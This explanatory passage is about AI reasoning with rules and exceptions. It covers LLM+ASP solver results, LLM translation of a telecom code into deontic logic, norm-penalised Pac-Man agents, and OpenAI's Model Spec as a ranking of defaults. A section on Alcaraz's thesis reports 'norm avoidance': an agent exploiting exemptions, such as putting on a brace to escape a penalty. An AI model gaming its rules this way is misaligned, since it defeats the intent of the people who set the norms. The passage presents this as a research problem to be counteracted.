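These tests measure whether a model can apply stated exceptions. Ruth relies on this ability if she puts her rules in a prompt, and the results suggest that she should not take it for granted. A solver, however, applies them without error once it has the rules. People hoped that language models might also excuse someone like Fay, whom no rule covers. That would require background knowledge, which invented words remove. A model that fails with "Kitylu" might do better with guests and shoes, or it might do worse, because its training text describes many homes where the custom differs from Ruth's.

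The problems also concern what is true rather than what ought to be, so nobody in them can break a rule. A model could get a perfect score and still confuse Dan with Ben. A good score on one test also doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Deveci and colleagues compared twelve model configurations and found that those with higher scores on the team's own test tended to score slightly lower on DEFREASING, which tests how properties pass down to subclasses.

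### Letting a solver do the reasoning

If a solver is more reliable with stated exceptions, a language model can translate the problem and leave the rest to the solver. The system by Ishay and Lee, called LLM+ASP, does this in four steps:

1. A model receives the problem in English, general instructions and a short guide to the syntax of answer set programs.
2. It writes a program, which the solver clingo runs.
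3. The model receives clingo's output, including any error messages.
4. It either accepts the result or rewrites the program and returns to step 2, up to a fixed number of revisions.

The instructions are the same for every kind of problem. The table shows average accuracy for five models from 2024 and 2025, with and without the solver.

| Test | Model alone (%) | With solver (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard logic-grid puzzles | 65.3 | 88.5 |
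| Larger logic-grid puzzles | 24.2 | 71.3 |
| Unusual Sudoku variants | 8.4 | 59.8 |
| Planning with disguised words | 64.2 | 72.6 |
| Default rules, sceptical | 59.0 | 90.5 |
| Default rules, credulous | 52.9 | 81.0 |
| BoardgameQA, conflicting rules with stated priorities | 84.7 | 82.4 |

The solver helped a lot with default rules, where a language model has to consider every stable model of the rules or find one that supports the conclusion. It did not help overall on BoardgameQA. Ishay and Lee suggest that language models can handle BoardgameQA with a learned procedure because the problem states which rule takes priority. They also mention that the models may have seen the test in training, since it appeared in 2023. House rules with explicit priorities look more like BoardgameQA, so adding a solver may not be worth the effort for a few such rules.

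Ishay and Lee then replaced clingo with a solver for classical, monotonic logic, and gave neither version a guide to the syntax. The classical version did better on the grid puzzles, but on default rules it scored 35.8 per cent on the sceptical questions and 35.0 on the credulous ones, where guessing gives 33.3. The clingo version scored 92.9 and 84.3. The classical version answered "unknown" to 94.5 per cent of the sceptical questions. Ruth's computer had the same trouble with Anna, and it recurs when a modern language model writes the rules.

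Revision accounts for most of the improvement, since average accuracy over all the tests was 54.6 per cent without it and 78.0 per cent with it. But revision mainly repairs mistakes that clingo can report. After revision, four of the models still had 258 faulty programs on the grid puzzles and Sudoku variants. Only 18 of these contained syntax errors and 9 ran out of time. The other 231 ran properly but described the wrong problem, so they gave a wrong answer or had no solution.

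The model that wrote the program also decides whether to accept the result, and it sometimes accepts a wrong one. Across all the tests, 5 per cent of the results that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted were wrong, as were 37 per cent of those that DeepSeek V3 accepted. Suppose a model translates Ruth's rules and leaves out this line:

```
exempt(X) :- permitted(X).
```

The program still runs and has a stable model, in which Eva ought to take off her shoes even though Ruth has told her to keep them on. Clingo reports no error because the program itself is valid. Ruth could find the mistake by reading the three short rules, but with three thousand she would need a way to test the translation. SocialBot largely avoided such errors by accepting only a few simple kinds of sentence about one topic.

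### Translating a legal code

Legislation is where a good translator would save the most work. According to Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, people with experience on large projects say that an expert can encode only four or five pages of law a day. Horner and colleagues had language models translate rules about complaints from the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. The procedure has three stages:

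1. A model splits the text into short passages. It breaks up long lists, because a model may overlook items in a long passage.
2. A model receives one passage with instructions and three worked examples. It names the basic statements, finds the if-then structure, identifies what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and writes the rules.
3. People check whether the rules cover the whole passage, and then check each rule for errors of syntax, meaning, obligation or permission, conditions and naming.

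The researchers tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and o3, on three subsections of the code. They describe the models' agreement with expert translations as promising. But the same model could produce different rules for the same passage, even with settings meant to make the output repeatable.

One clause prohibits a telephone company from closing a complaint unless the customer consents or the company has complied with one of three other clauses. In one translation that the researchers print, the model wrote four permissions to close a complaint but left out the prohibition. Without it, nothing forbids closing a complaint when none of the conditions is met, so the company has a weak permission to close every complaint. In another translation, the model turned a permission into an obligation, so that a company would have to close any complaint that a customer allowed it to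 close. The researchers say later versions of their instructions prevented the second error.

A third translation included the prohibition on closing a complaint but applied it only if the customer had not consented and the company had not complied with any of the three clauses. Horner and colleagues mark these conditions as unnecessary, since the permissions already cover the exceptions. The conditions also prevent the prohibition from applying when the company's records contain nothing about consent, because its program then cannot prove that the customer had not consented. The model had put the exceptions inside the rule, which was one of the two repairs that failed for Ruth in classical logic.

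The scoring is lenient about such errors. A passage gets full marks if it passes every check, and half marks if something is missing but each rule is otherwise perfect. The translation without its prohibition could therefore score 0.5, even though a company could use it to close every complaint. Horner and colleagues also compute a stricter score that counts only perfect translations, which is the better guide for anyone who plans to run the rules. A lawyer would still have to check the translated rules, because a correct proof from a mistranslated clause has no legal value.

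### Punishing violations during training

Norms can also guide an agent that chooses its actions by trial and error. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent receives rewards and learns which actions earn the most. In the Pac-Man game, Neufeld added the punishments as a second reward, which depends only on whether the theorem prover finds an action forbidden. For a situation s and an action a, it is

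R(s, a) = −1 if the norms forbid a in s, and 0 otherwise.

Under the norms, Pac-Man had to be benevolent, eating a person was not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person. Pac-Man was therefore forbidden to eat blue ghosts, although doing so earned 200 points. Changing the size of the punishment does not change which strategies count as fully compliant, because it scales the penalty for every violation by the same factor.

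Neufeld compared this method with a supervisor that blocks forbidden actions while the agent plays. On a small board with one ghost, the results over 1,000 games were:

| Use of the norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| punishment during training | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| blocking during play | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| both | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

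Punishment reduced the violations, but only blocking ended them. Blocking also ruined the agent's play, because the agent had learned a strategy it could no longer carry out. Neufeld compares this to a car whose planned route crosses private land, so that it has to turn back at the gate. An agent trained under the norms plans a different route from the start, which leaves the supervisor little to block.

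This system handles exceptions correctly. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost, the agents trained with punishments behaved exactly like those without norms. But the system has trouble with duties that arise from a violation. Suppose a robot at Ruth's door can take off its muddy overshoes, apologise for keeping them on, or do nothing, and can take only one action at a time. The duty to take them off forbids both other actions, so both receive the same punishment and the robot has no reason to learn to apologise. Neufeld suggests that graded punishments might help, but leaves open whether an agent could learn such cases from them.

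*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis, extends this approach. The learning agent is Pinocchio, who pursues rewards, and a set of advisers plays Jiminy Cricket. The advisers represent stakeholders, who may disagree. They argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation, and the outcome determines whether the agent has committed a violation. Writing down all the reasons for and against applying each norm is laborious, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data. This doesn't remove the translation problem, since someone still has to check that the extracted reasons are the right ones.

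The thesis also examines *norm avoidance*, in which an agent exploits the norms, for example by bringing about a situation in which one no longer applies. If Ruth's robot loses points for wearing overshoes indoors, and a brace exempts it, the easiest way to avoid the penalty may be to put on a brace, which violates no norm. Exceptions written for people like Ben, who can't choose whether to need a brace, give an agent that can choose a way to avoid the norm. Alcaraz proposes changes to the learning method that counteract this. Ruth could also add a rule that a brace does not count if someone put it on to avoid the shoe rule, but her program would then need information about why the brace is there. Handling preferences similarly required information about whether the assistant itself had caused a change.

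### Fixed rules and defaults in prose

Developers of language models also write norms for the models, usually in ordinary prose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 contains "root-level" rules, as well as user-level and guideline-level defaults that users or developers can override. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, links to a later version, dated 18 December 2025.

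OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and that when two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. For example, a fixed safety rule outranks a request for help making a bomb, but a default against abuse yields when someone asks the model to make fun of them. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the order in an earlier version was platform, developer, user, guideline and finally untrusted text.

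This closely resembles a prioritised default theory. In the notation of defeasible deontic logic, we could write the second example as:

- g: ⇒O ¬mock
- u: asked_to_mock ⇒P mock
- u > g

Rule g holds for everybody who has not asked for mockery. If the developer of a children's app bans mockery, the ban is a third rule that overrides u. This ranking follows *lex superior*, the principle that the higher authority prevails. Two instructions from the same user have equal authority, so resolving a conflict between them requires another principle, such as preferring the later one.

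The fixed, root-level rules look more like defaults at the top of the ranking than like strict rules in the logic. A strict rule has no exceptions. Users and developers cannot override a root-level rule, but OpenAI can still write an exception into it or change it in the next version. The difference matters when translating the document into logic, because a conflict between two strict rules would produce a contradiction.

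OpenAI also asks models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter, which no ranking of written rules can express. This could help with Fay. If Ruth tells an assistant that guests take off their shoes, it may recognise that she would not want a sleeping child woken for the sake of her carpet. But following the spirit of a rule also lets a model find exceptions that the rule's author would reject. The ranking does not guarantee a language model's behaviour, because the model has only learned to behave as the document describes, whereas a solver computes what follows from the ranking.

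Whether models keep to the ranking therefore has to be tested. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that OpenAI has begun to measure how well its models follow the document's principles. An overall compliance rate would not be enough to judge the defaults, because a model could obey every fixed rule by refusing all user overrides, or respect every user's wishes by accepting them all. A useful test would need pairs of conversations that differ only in who gives an instruction. Some should also introduce the overriding instruction after the model has committed to an answer, because GPT-5.1 did so badly in that situation with invented words.
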